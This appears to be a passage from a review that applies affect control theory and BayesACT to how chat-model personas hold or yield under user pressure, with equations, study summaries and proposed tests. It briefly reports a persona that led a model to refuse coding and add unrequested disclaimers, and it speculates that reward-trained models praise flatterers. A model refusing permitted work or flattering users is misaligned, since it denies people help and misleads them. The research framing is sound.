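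The study left out newer systems such as ChatGPT and Bard, although the researchers thought the theory might predict these better because they seem more human. Its ratings suggest that the choice of label will matter for chat models. Participants rated "a chatbot" as nearly neutral (0.09, −0.07, 0.74) and "a virtual assistant" as much nicer and more powerful (1.80, 1.60, 0.99). The same compliment could therefore disturb one identity and confirm the other.

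All these figures describe how people see machines. The participants read single sentences and rated the technology in them, so no machine had to respond. Shank and colleagues did not test the control principle, which they name as the next step for research on human-computer interaction.

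## BayesACT: identity as a belief that can change

The control principle cannot predict a machine's replies without a rule for when an identity changes, and Heise's version of the theory has no such rule. A researcher running the Interact program has to choose whether to look for an act that restores the identity of stern judge or for a new identity that fits the event. Heise later added an option for changing sentiments gradually, but the researcher still has to set the rate.

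In *Modeling Dynamic Identities and Uncertainty in Social Interactions*, Schröder, Hoey and Rogers call identities "paradoxical things", because most identity meanings are very stable, yet people constantly renegotiate them and sometimes change them dramatically. They propose BayesACT (Bayesian affect control theory), which treats an identity as a belief that can be more or less certain. An agent acts to confirm its identity, but it also uses each event as evidence about what that identity is.

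### From points to probabilities

In the original theory, a tutor's identity is a single point, such as (1.5, 1.5, −0.2). In BayesACT, it is a probability distribution over possible profiles. The agent keeps one distribution for itself and another for the other party. Hoey and colleagues represent these distributions with a few hundred sample profiles. A distribution can have several peaks, for example when the agent believes a stranger is either a nurse or a doctor.

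*Bayesian Affect Control Theory of Self* (Hoey and Schröder, 2015) applies this idea to the self. A person can hold several identities at once and be unsure about them. Someone who never gets to act out some of these identities feels increasingly inauthentic and looks for situations that relieve the feeling. The half-adopted roles that Lu and colleagues observed in chat models look a little like a probability distribution with two peaks, one for the judge and one for the default Assistant, but this is only an analogy.

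Deflection now affects how probable a state is. Each possible combination of sentiments and impressions gets a factor of

e^(−D/α)

where D is the deflection and α sets how much deflection matters. With α at its default of 1, each extra point of deflection makes a state about 2.7 times less probable. In the earlier example, reading the professor's yelling as a command cut one term of the deflection from 4.96 to 2.28. On that term alone, the command is nearly 15 times more probable.

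A further factor penalises changes of identity:

e^(−(f′ − f)²/β²)

Here f is the old sentiment, f′ is the new one, and β sets how easily the identity moves. Multiplying the two factors gives the probability of each new state. The most probable state therefore balances low deflection against closeness to the previous identity.

The agent updates its belief each time the other party acts. It first uses each sample to predict what the other party will do, assuming that people keep deflection low. After observing the actual act, it gives more weight to the samples that predicted something similar. It then draws a new set of samples, in which profiles with more weight appear more often. Joseph and Morgan give the example of watching one person instruct another. Over several such events, BayesACT can infer that the two are probably a teacher and a student.

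A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an agent's belief about its identity changes less when it is more certain. Suppose an agent thinks it is either a stern judge or a pushover, and that people are five times as likely to insult a pushover as a stern judge. If the agent is 99 percent sure it is a stern judge, one insult lowers its confidence to 95 percent. If it is only 60 percent sure, the same insult lowers its confidence to 23 percent, and "pushover" becomes the more probable identity.

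### How firmly an agent holds an identity

Reweighting can make an identity change suddenly. The β parameters also allow it to move gradually. Hoey and colleagues set these and related parameters separately for the agent and the other party:

| Parameter | Default | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.0 | Deflection matters less |
| β for the agent | 0.01 | The agent's own identity moves more |
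| β for the other party | 0.01 | The agent expects the other's identity to move more |
| Initial variance for the agent | 0.01 | The agent starts less sure of who it is |
| Initial variance for the other party | 0.01 | The agent starts less sure of who the other is |

They call β "inertia", which is confusing because a larger β means less resistance to change.

A small calculation shows what β does. The numbers are illustrative and cover only one rating, the judge's potency. The judge normally has a potency of 2.0, and a student's insult leaves an impression of 0.0. With the insult known and α set to 1, the most probable new identity is the value of f′ that minimises

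(f′ − τ)²/α + (f′ − f)²/β²

Setting the slope to zero gives

f′ = f + [β²/(α + β²)] × (τ − f)

The identity therefore moves a fixed share of the way towards the impression, about 1 percent for a firmly held identity (β = 0.1) and 50 percent for a loosely held one (β = 1).

| | Firm identity | Loose identity |
|---|---|---|
| Potency before the insult | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Potency after one insult | 1.98 | 1.00 |
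| Potency after three insults | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| Deflection left after one insult | 3.92 | 1.00 |

The figures for three insults hold if each insult leaves the same impression and the judge does nothing to repair it. At that rate, it would take about 70 insults to halve the firm identity's potency.

The last row shows how firmness affects behaviour. The insult initially causes a deflection of 4.0. The firm judge still has nearly all of it to remove, so the judge's next act should be noticeably more forceful than usual. The loose judge has already removed three quarters of it by accepting a weaker identity, and any corrective act aims only at a potency of 1.0. BayesACT treats compensation and relabelling as outcomes of the same process, and β helps determine which dominates.

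This flexibility also makes the model easier to fit after the fact. There is no established value of β for a chat model's persona, so a researcher could choose a small β whenever the persona holds and a large one whenever it gives way. The model would then fit every conversation without predicting any. To avoid this, the researcher would have to estimate β from some conversations and use it to predict others.

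### Deflection against reward

An agent may also step out of character because it expects a higher reward for doing so. BayesACT can represent this because it is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that chooses actions by their expected reward without knowing the exact state of the world. In BayesACT, the reward is the sum of a task reward and a penalty for deflection. Hoey and colleagues do not settle how best to balance the two.

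Each action also has both content and manner. A tutor can give a student the same exercise by saying "Do this exercise now!" or by mildly suggesting that the student try it. The content affects progress on the task, and the manner has an EPA profile that affects deflection.

Hoey and colleagues built such a tutor for practice questions from the Graduate Record Exam, an American admissions test. Students answered multiple-choice questions and could react by clicking prepared remarks, such as a complaint that a question was too hard. The tutor's reward depended on the student's skill level and on low deflection. The researchers also built into the model the assumption that students progress more easily when deflection is low, so the experiment did not test it.

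Ten people used this tutor, and ten used a version that chose the manner of its responses at random. Average deflection was 2.9 with the BayesACT tutor and 4.5 with the random one. Users found the BayesACT tutor's dialogue more natural and its responses less awkward, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed using the tutor or felt emotionally connected to it. Random responses are easy to improve on, since the prepared remarks included a suggestion that the student might be "just too stupid for this". Comparing the BayesACT tutor with one that was simply polite would have been a harder test.

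The reward term suggests another way a chat model could lose a persona. If training has rewarded the model for pleasing users, a model playing a stern judge might praise a flatterer while its representation of the judge stays the same. If this inference from BayesACT is right, the judge should become stern again once there is nothing to gain from praise.

### Learning who the other party is

When both identities are known and fixed, BayesACT reproduces the predictions of Heise's Interact program. Hoey and colleagues then ran 20 trials in which two simulated agents each knew their own identity but not the other's, and started with an average profile, (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), as their guess. In each trial, the agents took turns acting for 50 steps, and the researchers added noise to each act before the other agent observed it.

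The agents' guesses usually came close to the true identities within about 15 steps. This worked even with enough noise to turn "apprehend" into "confide in", but it failed at an extreme noise level. In one trial, the identities were closest to "lady" and "shoplifter", which fit together badly. The agents identified each other quickly, but deflection remained as high as Interact predicted for that pair.

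The learning depended partly on random noise that the researchers added to the samples at each step. Because the model assumes that identities hardly change, the samples otherwise tended to collapse onto whichever initial guess was nearest the truth. With 200 samples, the noise could move a rating by up to about 0.17, far more than the β of 0.001 used in these trials. The β values alone therefore don't show how readily the agents could revise their views of each other.

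In another set of simulations, one agent switched back and forth between two identities. Its partner could follow when the identity moved by up to about 0.1 per step. At that speed, the partner's squared error was above 1.0 in only 4 of 200 steps. In an example at 0.25 per step, the partner's estimate of the first agent's evaluation lagged by about 30 steps, which could easily be longer than a whole conversation with a chat model.

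Both parties in these simulations behaved as affect control theory predicts. The results show that such agents can recognise one another, but a human user may behave quite differently.

### Cooperation in a network

Jung and Hoey compared BayesACT agents with human behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the networked version, each player makes one choice per round and applies it to all its neighbours.

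The researchers ran about 3,000 games, each with 169 agents and 60 rounds. Some of these games were between agents that imitated their neighbours. The BayesACT agents saw themselves and their opponents as mixtures of a friend, rated (2.8, 1.9, 1.4), and a scrooge, rated (−2.2, −0.2, −0.5). According to the equations, a friend cooperates even with a scrooge, to try to reform it, while a scrooge abandons a friend. In other games, the researchers replaced these identities and the ratings of the two moves with ratings from people who had played the game.

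Earlier experiments had found five patterns in human play. One of them, moody conditional cooperation, has two parts: people tend to repeat their previous move, and they cooperate more when their neighbours do. The agents reproduced the patterns to very different degrees:

| Human pattern | Default ratings | Ratings from players |
|---|---|---|
| The shape of the network makes little difference | 96.1% of rounds | 90.7% of rounds |
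| Cooperation falls over time | Not reproduced | Not reproduced |
| People who cooperate more earn less | 100% of settings | 74.1% of settings |
| People tend to repeat their last move | 100% of settings | 4% of settings |
| People cooperate more when their neighbours do | 22% of settings | 44% of settings |
| Most people mix the two moves and few always make the same one | All settings without planning time | No settings |

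Jung and Hoey count four of the five patterns as reproduced, with moody conditional cooperation only partly so. The imitating agents reproduced one. But using ratings from real players made the match worse in several rows and nearly removed the tendency to repeat a move. Jung and Hoey think the default ratings worked better here because they put cooperation and defection further apart, causing larger deflections and stronger reactions. If so, part of the agents' resemblance to people came from exaggerated ratings.

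The agents also stayed too cooperative. People typically start by cooperating 55 to 70 percent of the time and fall to 20 to 40 percent or less within about 20 rounds, but the agents' cooperation rarely changed by more than 5 percent. Jung and Hoey suggest that identities changed too slowly at the default β, so agents took too long to form a worse impression of a partner who defected, but they did not test a larger β.

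As this failure illustrates, any agent that is slow to revise its view of others will keep treating a hostile partner as a friend. BayesACT has separate β values for self and other, so an agent could in principle be firm about its own identity and quick to revise its view of others. A chat model playing a judge would need to do both to remain stern while recognising that a friendly student has started to manipulate it.

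### When feelings outweigh reasoning

The original BayesACT represented identities only as EPA profiles. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* added a separate belief about whether someone is, for example, a nurse or a doctor, and proposed that uncertainty sets the balance between this factual belief and the feelings attached to it.

In its main example, an observer sees a woman in a white coat in a hospital and, perhaps because of a gender stereotype, thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she is a nurse. If she then orders someone to do something, she seems more powerful, and the observer shifts towards "doctor" because doctors have a higher potency rating than nurses (2.95 against 1.9). Conversely, learning that she is a doctor makes her seem more powerful.

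A formula links each label x to a feeling y:

G(x, y) = c·e^(−(y − M(x))²/γ²)

M(x) is the usual rating of the label, c is a constant, and γ sets how loosely feelings and labels correspond. The original theory is the special case in which γ is zero and every label has exactly one profile. Strong evidence that the woman is a nurse or a doctor mostly determines the observer's conclusion, but feelings have more influence when the two are equally likely.

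The paper uses this mechanism to simulate cognitive dissonance, the tendency to adjust a belief that conflicts with one's self-image. A child receives a prize and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it is bad. But the child has a positive identity, and good people expect to have good things. Combining this expectation with the child's initial belief lowers the probability that the prize is bad to 34 percent. The probability falls only to 64 percent if the child's positive identity is less certain, and almost to zero if it is more certain. A person can therefore maintain a firm identity by distorting their judgment of the facts.

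In another simulation, about conformity, a participant initially sees a 10 percent chance that an answer is wrong. This rises to 67 percent after five other people reject the answer and to 99.5 percent after ten. However, the simulation treats each person's choice as fairly reliable evidence, so the participant could change sides through ordinary reasoning, without any desire to fit in. The same ambiguity arises when a chat model changes its answer after a user insists that it is wrong.

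The starting probabilities in both simulations are assumptions, so the results show only that the mechanism can produce such effects. In a later article, Hoey and Schröder simulate a coal miner interacting with an environmentalist and outline how researchers might test their ideas about uncertainty empirically. If language models also update beliefs about identity in this way, which is a separate question, how a user treats a persona should affect it more when the system prompt says little about who the persona is.

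### Many identities behind one profile

Like the original theory, BayesACT can produce labels that match a profile but make no sense in the setting. Joseph and Morgan cite a simulation by Schröder and colleagues in which two agents came to agree that one of them was a "conservative" and the other a "great grandmother". The profiles fit how the agents had treated each other, but people would be more likely to pair a conservative with a liberal, or a great grandmother with a great grandchild.

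The labels can also imply too much. In an example from *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, a doctor harasses a patient. The profile that best explains the event is (−4.3, 1.4, 1.7), and the nearest label is "rapist", although nothing in the event shows that the doctor raped anyone.

Limiting the labels to those that fit the setting doesn't always help. Joseph and Morgan ask whether a doctor is more likely to punch a patient or a trespasser. A hospital setting favours "patient", but the violence of the act favours "trespasser", so people have to combine both kinds of information.

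Their alternative, Latent Cognitive Social Spaces, adds social traits, such as age and gender, and associations between roles to the three EPA ratings. It calculates a separate deflection for each kind of information and combines them in a weighted sum. They tested it by asking 78 Americans 40 questions, each with two labels to choose from. One question was whether Ethel, who is talking to someone, is a grandmother or a college student. The affect equations slightly favour "college student", but respondents expected someone called Ethel to be about 73 years old.

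The combined model's predictions of what share of people would choose each label were off by 10.9 percentage points on average, compared with 24.3 for affect control theory. On eight questions where feelings barely distinguished the labels but traits or associations did, affect control theory was off by 50.6 points. Predicting an even split would have done better, because it can never be off by more than 50 points. When the questions gave no information about traits or associations, the theory's average error was only 11.9 points.

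The comparison gives the combined model some advantage, because Joseph and Morgan fitted its weights to the survey answers and set the strength of the associations by hand, while affect control theory used existing equations. The combined model had trouble when feelings and associations pointed to different labels, as when respondents had to say whether a soccer coach would hurt a player or a goon. Joseph and Morgan tested the original theory and left BayesACT for future work.

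The 2019 version of BayesACT could use knowledge about roles as part of its factual belief, but someone still has to supply that knowledge. EPA ratings alone could also fail to show a change in a chat model's persona. If a judge and a headmaster have similar EPA profiles, a model could switch from one to the other with no visible change in its ratings. A researcher would also have to check whether the model was still doing a judge's work, such as ruling on motions.

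## How to test the theory on a chat model

Researchers need to predict the reply before they see what the model writes. Otherwise, they can make almost any answer from the practice judge fit the theory, by reading a cold reply to the compliment as correction and a warm one as relabelling. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, they have to rate the persona, the user's message and the model's reply on the same three scales.

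### Measuring the persona and its acts

Measurement starts before the user applies any pressure. The system prompt's wording is a poor guide to the persona, because the model may not follow it. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) separates the requested persona from the model's actual behaviour, and measures that behaviour as an average score over the replies the model might give. A researcher could do the same with EPA ratings by having the persona answer neutral questions many times and asking people to rate the character who seems to be speaking. Their average rating is the sentiment, f. The replies also show how the persona usually treats a user, which is the baseline for judging any later change.

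Models do not always adopt the persona they are given. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) describes a librarian persona that led Opus, a Claude model, to produce no code in a fifth of cases and to add disclaimers in most. The same persona had almost no effect on GPT-5.5. If a model never adopts the persona, its failure to correct a user would not count against the theory.

Survey dictionaries provide a second estimate of a persona's profile. In the dictionary that Mostafavi and colleagues use, a judge has the profile (1.15, 2.53, −0.22), which is slightly good, very powerful and neither quiet nor lively. If people rate the judge the model plays as much nicer and weaker than this, the calculations should use the profile from those ratings, because that is the character the model would have to maintain.

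Each turn then becomes an event, such as "student flatters judge". Coders have to choose the verb from the whole message, including its tone. *Generating Emotionally Aligned Responses in Neural Dialogue Systems using Affect Control Theory* (Asghar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2020) describes "Could you please make me some tea" as a request and "Go make me some tea" as more of a command. A single chat reply might thank the student, deny a motion and ask a question, so before they start, the coders need a rule for choosing the main act. They should also work without knowing which reply the theory predicts.

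The ratings of these verbs should come from people, not from the model under test. In *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions* (2025), Tak and colleagues found that language models' impressions of an event depended overwhelmingly on who the actor was rather than on what the actor did. A model with this bias might rate a villain's kind reply as villainous, so the persona would look stable even though it had changed.

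Mostafavi and colleagues estimate that rating 5,000 words takes over 125,000 judgments and 400 hours of respondents' time, so they trained a program to imitate the raters. They started from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and trained it on artificial sentences such as "Happy employee greets bossy employer" to output the survey profile of each word. To rate a new verb, the program places it in hundreds of such sentences and averages the results. On verbs left out of its training, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.87 for evaluation, 0.80 for potency and 0.79 for activity. It can also distinguish the verb "judge", which is unpleasant at −1.83, from the noun.

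Asghar and colleagues rated whole sentences automatically. They used DeepMoji, a neural network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fits a text. Two people rated the emojis for evaluation, potency and activity, and the system averaged these ratings, weighting each emoji by how well it fitted the sentence. "I hate you" scored (−1.63, 0.85, 0.49), close to "malign". Judges approved 73.9 percent of the profiles for 100 lines from films. The poor ones included "I quit", which scored only −0.1 on evaluation. A method that gets about a quarter of sentences wrong can help sort many conversations, but people should rate the replies the test depends on.

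### Predicting the next reply

Once the persona, the user and the message have numbers, the Interact program can calculate the act that would best reduce deflection. This act depends heavily on the identities. In Asghar and colleagues' examples, the best answer to a friend's "I hate you" has the profile (2.52, 2.52, −0.41), near "care for". Between enemies, the best answer to the same words is (−0.27, 0.35, 0.77), near "bellow at". The deflection is 17.09 for the friends and 2.21 for the enemies, because hatred is more consistent with being enemies.

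The researcher then collects the model's reply, codes it in the same way and measures its distance from the predicted profile. This takes dozens of samples because the model can answer the same conversation differently each time. A control conversation, identical except that the user's last message is neutral, shows how the persona would have replied anyway. If the test uses BayesACT, the researcher also has to set β in advance.

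A reply close to the prediction would not be enough to confirm the theory, because at least four simpler theories also describe how a persona behaves under pressure.

The simplest is a **fixed habit**, in which the model keeps producing stern replies whatever the student does.

Under **mirroring**, the model matches the tone of the last message. It is warm after a compliment and hostile after an insult.

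A **pull to the trained default** would draw every persona back towards the helpful Assistant. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* offers this as one interpretation of its results, but notes that other explanations, such as differences in role-play training, predict the same outcome. Measurements inside the model could help test for this pull. Lu and colleagues link the default persona to a direction in the model's internal activity, which they call the Assistant Axis. If a villain softens because of the pull, the activity should move towards the Assistant end of this axis.

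The last rival explanation is **inference about which character is speaking**. In the account by Marks and colleagues, a model predicts what a character would write next. The user's treatment of the character is evidence about who that character is, so if the user keeps thanking a villain for being gentle, the model may infer that the character is gentle.

Affect control theory makes four predictions that help to tell it apart from these rivals:

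| Affect control theory | Fixed habit | Mirroring | Pull to the default | Inference about the character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The return is stronger after a larger deflection | True of impressions, but not of acts | The opposite | Deflection makes no difference | The opposite |
| The return works in both directions: an insulted nurse becomes kind again, and a praised villain becomes harsh again | The same | No return until the user's tone changes | Only the nurse returns | A return only if the user's evidence is weak |
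| The persona compensates by going beyond its usual behaviour | No | No | No | Only if such characters usually do so in the training text |
| The persona takes a new identity when correction fails, and then defends it | No | No lasting change | The new identity is always the Assistant | A new identity, but no failed correction first |

A fixed habit is the hardest of these explanations to rule out because either habit or control could produce the recovery, as with the professor's ordinary suggestions.

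### A villain receives a compliment

Suppose a model plays a villain with an evaluation of −2.0. The user has the ratings that Shank and colleagues use for "a person", with an evaluation of 0.92 and a potency of 0.59. If the villain's acts always have a potency and activity of 1, the equation for the actor's evaluation becomes

A′e = −0.363 + 0.428Ae + (0.501 + 0.066Ae)Be

Here Ae is how good the villain seems before acting, and Be is how nice the act is. On a normal turn, Ae is −2.0, and an act with a Be of about −2.1 keeps it there.

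Suppose the user now thanks the villain for being so gentle, and this raises the impression of the villain to −1.0. To bring it back to −2.0 in one step, the villain must do something rated −2.8, which is distinctly harsher than usual. If a more lavish compliment raises the impression to 0, the act must be rated −3.3. If an insult instead lowers the impression to −2.5, a milder act rated −1.7 is enough, because the villain now seems worse than a villain should.

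The villain's usual act alone would lower the impression by 0.7 points after the first compliment and by 1.4 points after the second. The recovery is larger after the larger disturbance, even though the villain acts the same way both times.

To compare all the accounts, suppose that the compliment has an evaluation of 2.0 and the insult −2.0. Mirroring takes the villain's reply halfway from its usual act to the user's. The pull to the default takes it a quarter of the way to a typical act of the Assistant, rated 2.0. Under inference about the character, the model accepts the new impression as the villain's true identity and chooses an act that confirms it. The replies then have these evaluations:

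| Account | After the compliment | After the insult |
|---|---|---|
| Affect control | −2.8 | −1.7 |
| Fixed habit | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Mirroring | −0.1 | −2.1 |
| Pull to the default | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Inference about the character | −0.5 | −3.2 |

Of the accounts here, only affect control theory predicts that the villain will be harsher after the compliment than after the insult. The exact sizes of the effects depend on the assumptions, but changing the strength of the mirroring or the pull would not reverse the order.

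The insult is the less reliable half of this example because it may also make the villain seem weak. The full calculation could then predict a more forceful act that is not especially mild. A researcher would need to solve for all three ratings before collecting any replies.

Measurement error is another difficulty. The compliment makes the villain's act harsher by about 0.7, but Mostafavi and colleagues' program is off by 0.73 on average when it rates a verb's evaluation. Even ratings from surveys of people vary. Evaluations in the Indiana dictionary differ by 0.54 on average from those in the dictionary used to train the program, for verbs that appear in both. The test therefore needs one source of ratings throughout and enough different acts for the errors to average out.

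Testing for relabelling takes a longer conversation. The user could treat every threat as a sign of affection, so that no harsh act restores the villain's reputation. If the model starts to present the character as a gruff protector, the user then turns hostile. A persona that has taken on the new identity should try to show that it is protective. A mirroring model would become hostile too. A model that had returned to its default would offer help as the Assistant would, with no trace of the protector.

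A model that only infers how its character would behave could still imitate affect control in one important case, when a villain is praised. Fiction contains many villains who answer praise with contempt, and a model that predicts characters well might reproduce this without comparing anything to a reference value. If people behave as Heise thought, text about people should also contain the pattern. Using an invented role with no familiar scenes would make such imitation harder. But even if a model passed that test, the result would only show that the theory predicts its replies, not that anything like Heise's loop operates inside it.

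### Systems with the theory built in

No published study appears to have put a chat persona under pressure and used its replies to calculate how far the impressions moved from the sentiments. Several groups have built affect control theory into machines. These systems can show that the calculations are practical, but their designers supply the control loop, so their behaviour is not evidence that an ordinary chat model has one.

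In Asghar and colleagues' system, the theory is used to set a target profile for the reply, and a neural network then generates the words, but this second step worked poorly. When the researchers supplied the target profiles themselves, judges found that only 23.1 percent of replies from one version of the network, and 27.6 percent from another, suited both the message and the target. The networks were small by later standards and were trained on about 220,000 exchanges from film scripts. A current chat model would probably express a given tone much better.

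A physical robot can use more than words. In *EmoACT*, Corrao, Nardelli and colleagues (2025) programmed a humanoid robot called Pepper to estimate what a person thinks of it from the person's facial expression, gaze and distance. The robot also told a story and asked the person to choose what happened next. If the person accepted its offer to speak to a foreign character, for example, the robot's evaluation and activity rose. The program compared the person's impression of the robot with the robot's fixed identity, calculated an emotion and displayed it through eye colour and body movements.

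The robot therefore had a reference, a perception and a mismatch, but it did not choose acts to reduce the mismatch. Its identity was also always positive, so the experiment could not include anything like the praised villain. Corrao and colleagues measured how people saw the robot. Fourteen people compared an unemotional version with one that showed emotions only after story choices, and sixteen compared the unemotional version with one that showed emotions at every new sentence. The second group rated the emotional robot higher for emotional experience (p = 0.07) and agency (p = 0.095). These differences counted as significant only because the researchers had set a lenient threshold of 0.1.

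Lithoxoidou, Eleftherakis and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test by measuring ChatGPT's replies. *Advancing Affective Intelligence in Virtual Agents Using Affect Control Theory* describes the animated life coach they built, called AvataRena. The system used DeepMoji to find the emoji that best fitted a user's message, converted it to an EPA profile and used Interact to calculate the best response. It then prompted ChatGPT to answer in a matching manner, such as "positive, empowering and energetic".

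The researchers gave the coach 1,480 questions and answers from a counselling database, with and without these instructions about manner. They converted each reply to an EPA profile and measured how far it was from the response that Interact recommended. The average distance was 14.76 with the instructions and 24.07 without them.

Lithoxoidou and colleagues call this measure deflection, but it compares a reply with a recommended reply, while Heise's deflection compares impressions with sentiments. They define it as an ordinary distance, but their averages are almost certainly squared distances, because opposite corners of the EPA scales are only about 15 apart. The improvement shows that ChatGPT can adopt a tone when told to, but not that it would choose that tone to protect an identity.

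Of the replies given without instructions, 84 percent had profiles closest to "applaud" or "cheer", whatever the user had asked, compared with 30 percent of those given with instructions. The pattern in the replies without instructions looks like a fixed habit of encouragement, which one would expect from a model that does not adjust its manner to the last event.

However, the rating method may have exaggerated the habit. Five volunteers rated the emojis from 0 to 5, while Interact's scales run from −4.3 to 4.3. If the researchers entered the ratings unchanged, no message or reply could count as bad, weak or quiet. The broken-heart emoji received a mildly pleasant profile of (0.43, 1.33, 0.72), which Interact matched to "grasp", and it recommended "cheer" as the response. Several of the published replies that the model wrote without instructions soberly advise seeing a therapist or talking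 to a partner, which few people would call cheering.

Each exchange was also a single question and answer, and nobody challenged the coach's identity. So the study could not show whether the coach would correct a disturbance, compensate for it or take on a new role. Rating the same replies on scales that allow negative values would at least show how much of the 84 percent comes from ChatGPT's own manner.

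## How language models rate words and social events

If a chat model defends a persona in the way Heise described, it needs sentiments to defend and impressions to compare with them. People supply both in the tests outlined so far, but a control loop inside the model would have to use the model's own associations, which may differ from people's. For example, a model that strongly associated judges with kindness would have little to correct after the student's compliment.

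Researchers can look for these associations by giving models the same rating tasks they give survey participants. Language models do fairly well on single words, but they did badly in the main study of events.

### Sentiments about single words

*Affective connotations according to LLMs* (Combs, Dametto and colleagues, 2025) compares word ratings by GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 with ratings by people in the United States, France and Germany. The models rated English, French and German words of four types that matter in affect control theory: identities, behaviours, settings, and modifiers such as "kind" in "kind judge".

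The models' ratings correlated strongly with people's, so when people rate one word as better or stronger than another, a model usually does too. But the models' ratings tended to be too extreme, which can happen even when the correlation is strong.

This matters for deflection because the formula squares every difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's ratings are all 25 percent further from zero than people's. In the example of the professor who yells at a student, the professor's evaluation would then start at 2.13 instead of 1.70, and the standard equation would lower it to −0.75 instead of −0.53. This rating alone would add 8.26 to deflection instead of 4.96. The event would be rated about two thirds more disturbing, even though the model and the human raters agreed on which words are good and which are bad.

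Combs and colleagues also found that the relations among the three scales in the models' ratings only loosely resembled those in human ratings. If a model tied goodness to power more closely than people do, for instance, it would rate a powerful judge as nicer, and the acts calculated for the judge would be gentler than those calculated from human ratings.

The models tended to do better on English words, though this varied with the scale and the type of word. This is a problem for personas in other languages, because a model that applied Americans' feelings about employers in German would start with the wrong reference for a German boss.

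Psycholinguists use three similar scales: valence (how pleasant a feeling a word provokes), arousal (how intense the feeling is) and dominance (how much in control it makes people feel). Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, compared ratings from two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3.1 with existing human ratings. They used 695 English words that children learn early, and averaged ten ratings of each word from each model.

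The correlation between model and human ratings was below 0.45 for arousal in all four models, but higher for valence. Hagihara and Miyazawa grouped 21 kinds of rating by how closely the models' ratings matched people's, and arousal and dominance were both in the least human-like group for at least two of the models.

The models also made different errors on arousal. In the human ratings, arousal has almost no relation to the age at which children learn a word (a correlation of −0.03). In GPT-4o's ratings, more arousing words tended to be learned earlier (−0.25), while in the smaller GPT-4o-mini's they tended to be learned later (0.25). Giving the models 10 to 50 percent of the human ratings as a guide brought no clear improvement.

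*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) used a different set of human ratings, the Glasgow norms, and found that models agreed with people better on arousal and valence than on dominance and gender. So models aren't always weak on arousal, but they did poorly on dominance in both studies.

This doesn't show that models misjudge potency to the same degree, because the two scales measure different things. A tyrant is very powerful, but thinking about one doesn't make most people feel in control. Similarly, grief can be intense without being lively. Still, these studies are a reason to check a model's potency and activity ratings separately rather than rely on a good overall correlation.

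### Differences between models

Models could agree with people equally well on average and still disagree with one another about particular roles. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured this with newer models than the other word studies. They collected 74.9 million ratings of more than 100,000 words from ten open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, on 14 scales. They then treated each rating as a sum:

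rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" term is the part of a rating that all the models share, such as the pleasantness of "birthday". The "model" term is a model's general tendency to give high or low numbers. The product measures how a particular model rates a particular word after removing the other two terms. It accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation on average, but only 4.8 percent for valence, 22.6 percent for arousal and 34.0 percent for gender associations.

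A researcher who uses one model's ratings to predict another model's replies is unlikely to be far wrong about whether a role is good or bad, but could be further off about how lively it is. The figure for arousal may be inflated, however, because the prompt's scale ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm, and Kriegmair and Wulff reversed the answers afterwards. If a model sometimes used the more natural direction, with higher numbers for more excitement, its ratings of some words would look unusual.

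These individual differences in ratings seem to be real features of each model. A model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from those of other models. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences also predict how a model behaves.

They found that for all ten models, averaging five randomly sampled answers matched human ratings slightly better than using the model's single most likely answer. Averaging may also work better for measuring a persona's sentiments.

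The prompting method can also affect how extreme the ratings are. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) compares three methods on two more recent models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. In the first, the model rates each outcome in a separate prompt. In the second, it sees its own earlier ratings, and in the third, it rates all the outcomes in one list. According to the paper, the list format alone could lead a model to spread its answers across the scale. Hagihara and Miyazawa used such a list, with all 695 words in one prompt.

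For a persona's sentiments, separate prompts seem the safest choice, because a list or a running history brings other judgments into the rating.

### Impressions of events

In *Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, Tak, Bolourani, Shank and Gratch found that models' impressions depend overwhelmingly on who the actor is. They generated nearly 26,000 short social events, systematically varying the emotional ratings of the elements, and compared the models' impressions with the predictions of affect control theory, as Tak (2025) describes in *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)*.

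When people judge how good someone seems after an event, the actor and the act matter about equally, and the recipient matters too. Most of the models that Tak and colleagues tested relied mainly on the actor. They would rate a professor who praises a student and a professor who insults one about the same.

The researchers also tested whether this comes from alignment training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model to people's preferences. They compared several models built on Llama 3, including Meta's Instruct version, Tulu 3 and a version distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, with GPT-4 as a baseline. Alignment training had no consistent effect. It made some models more extreme in their preferences and moved others further from the theory's predictions. Tak writes that in nearly every case the changes were hard to predict and rarely made the models more sensitive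 to context.

One limitation is that Tak and colleagues compared the models with the equations, which Shank and colleagues found often mispredict people's ratings of potency, even for human actors. Such errors could explain moderate disagreement, but not why a model would ignore the act, because the equations' weight for the act comes from people's ratings.

A more serious limitation is that the study focused on impressions of gender. Kriegmair and Wulff's models disagreed most on this scale, and it was one of the two on which the models in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* did worst. An identity such as "nurse" or "mechanic" is also plausibly a better guide to someone's likely gender than to how nice that person seems after hitting somebody. The models might therefore respond more to acts when asked to rate niceness or strength.

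The models are also old. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and the Llama 3 family in 2024. Nobody appears to have published the same test on the models most people use in late 2026, so the finding may not hold for them.

### A loop with no error to correct

If the finding holds, and applies to a model's own persona as well as to characters in a test, the control loop would have a reference but almost no mismatch. If an event barely changes the impression of the actor, that impression stays close to the sentiment, so their squared difference stays close to zero.

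The table below shows what the professor's evaluation would be if a model reproduced only part of the drop that yelling at a student causes in people's ratings. The last column gives the evaluation the next act would need to bring the professor back to 1.70 in one step, calculated with the same simplified equation as before.

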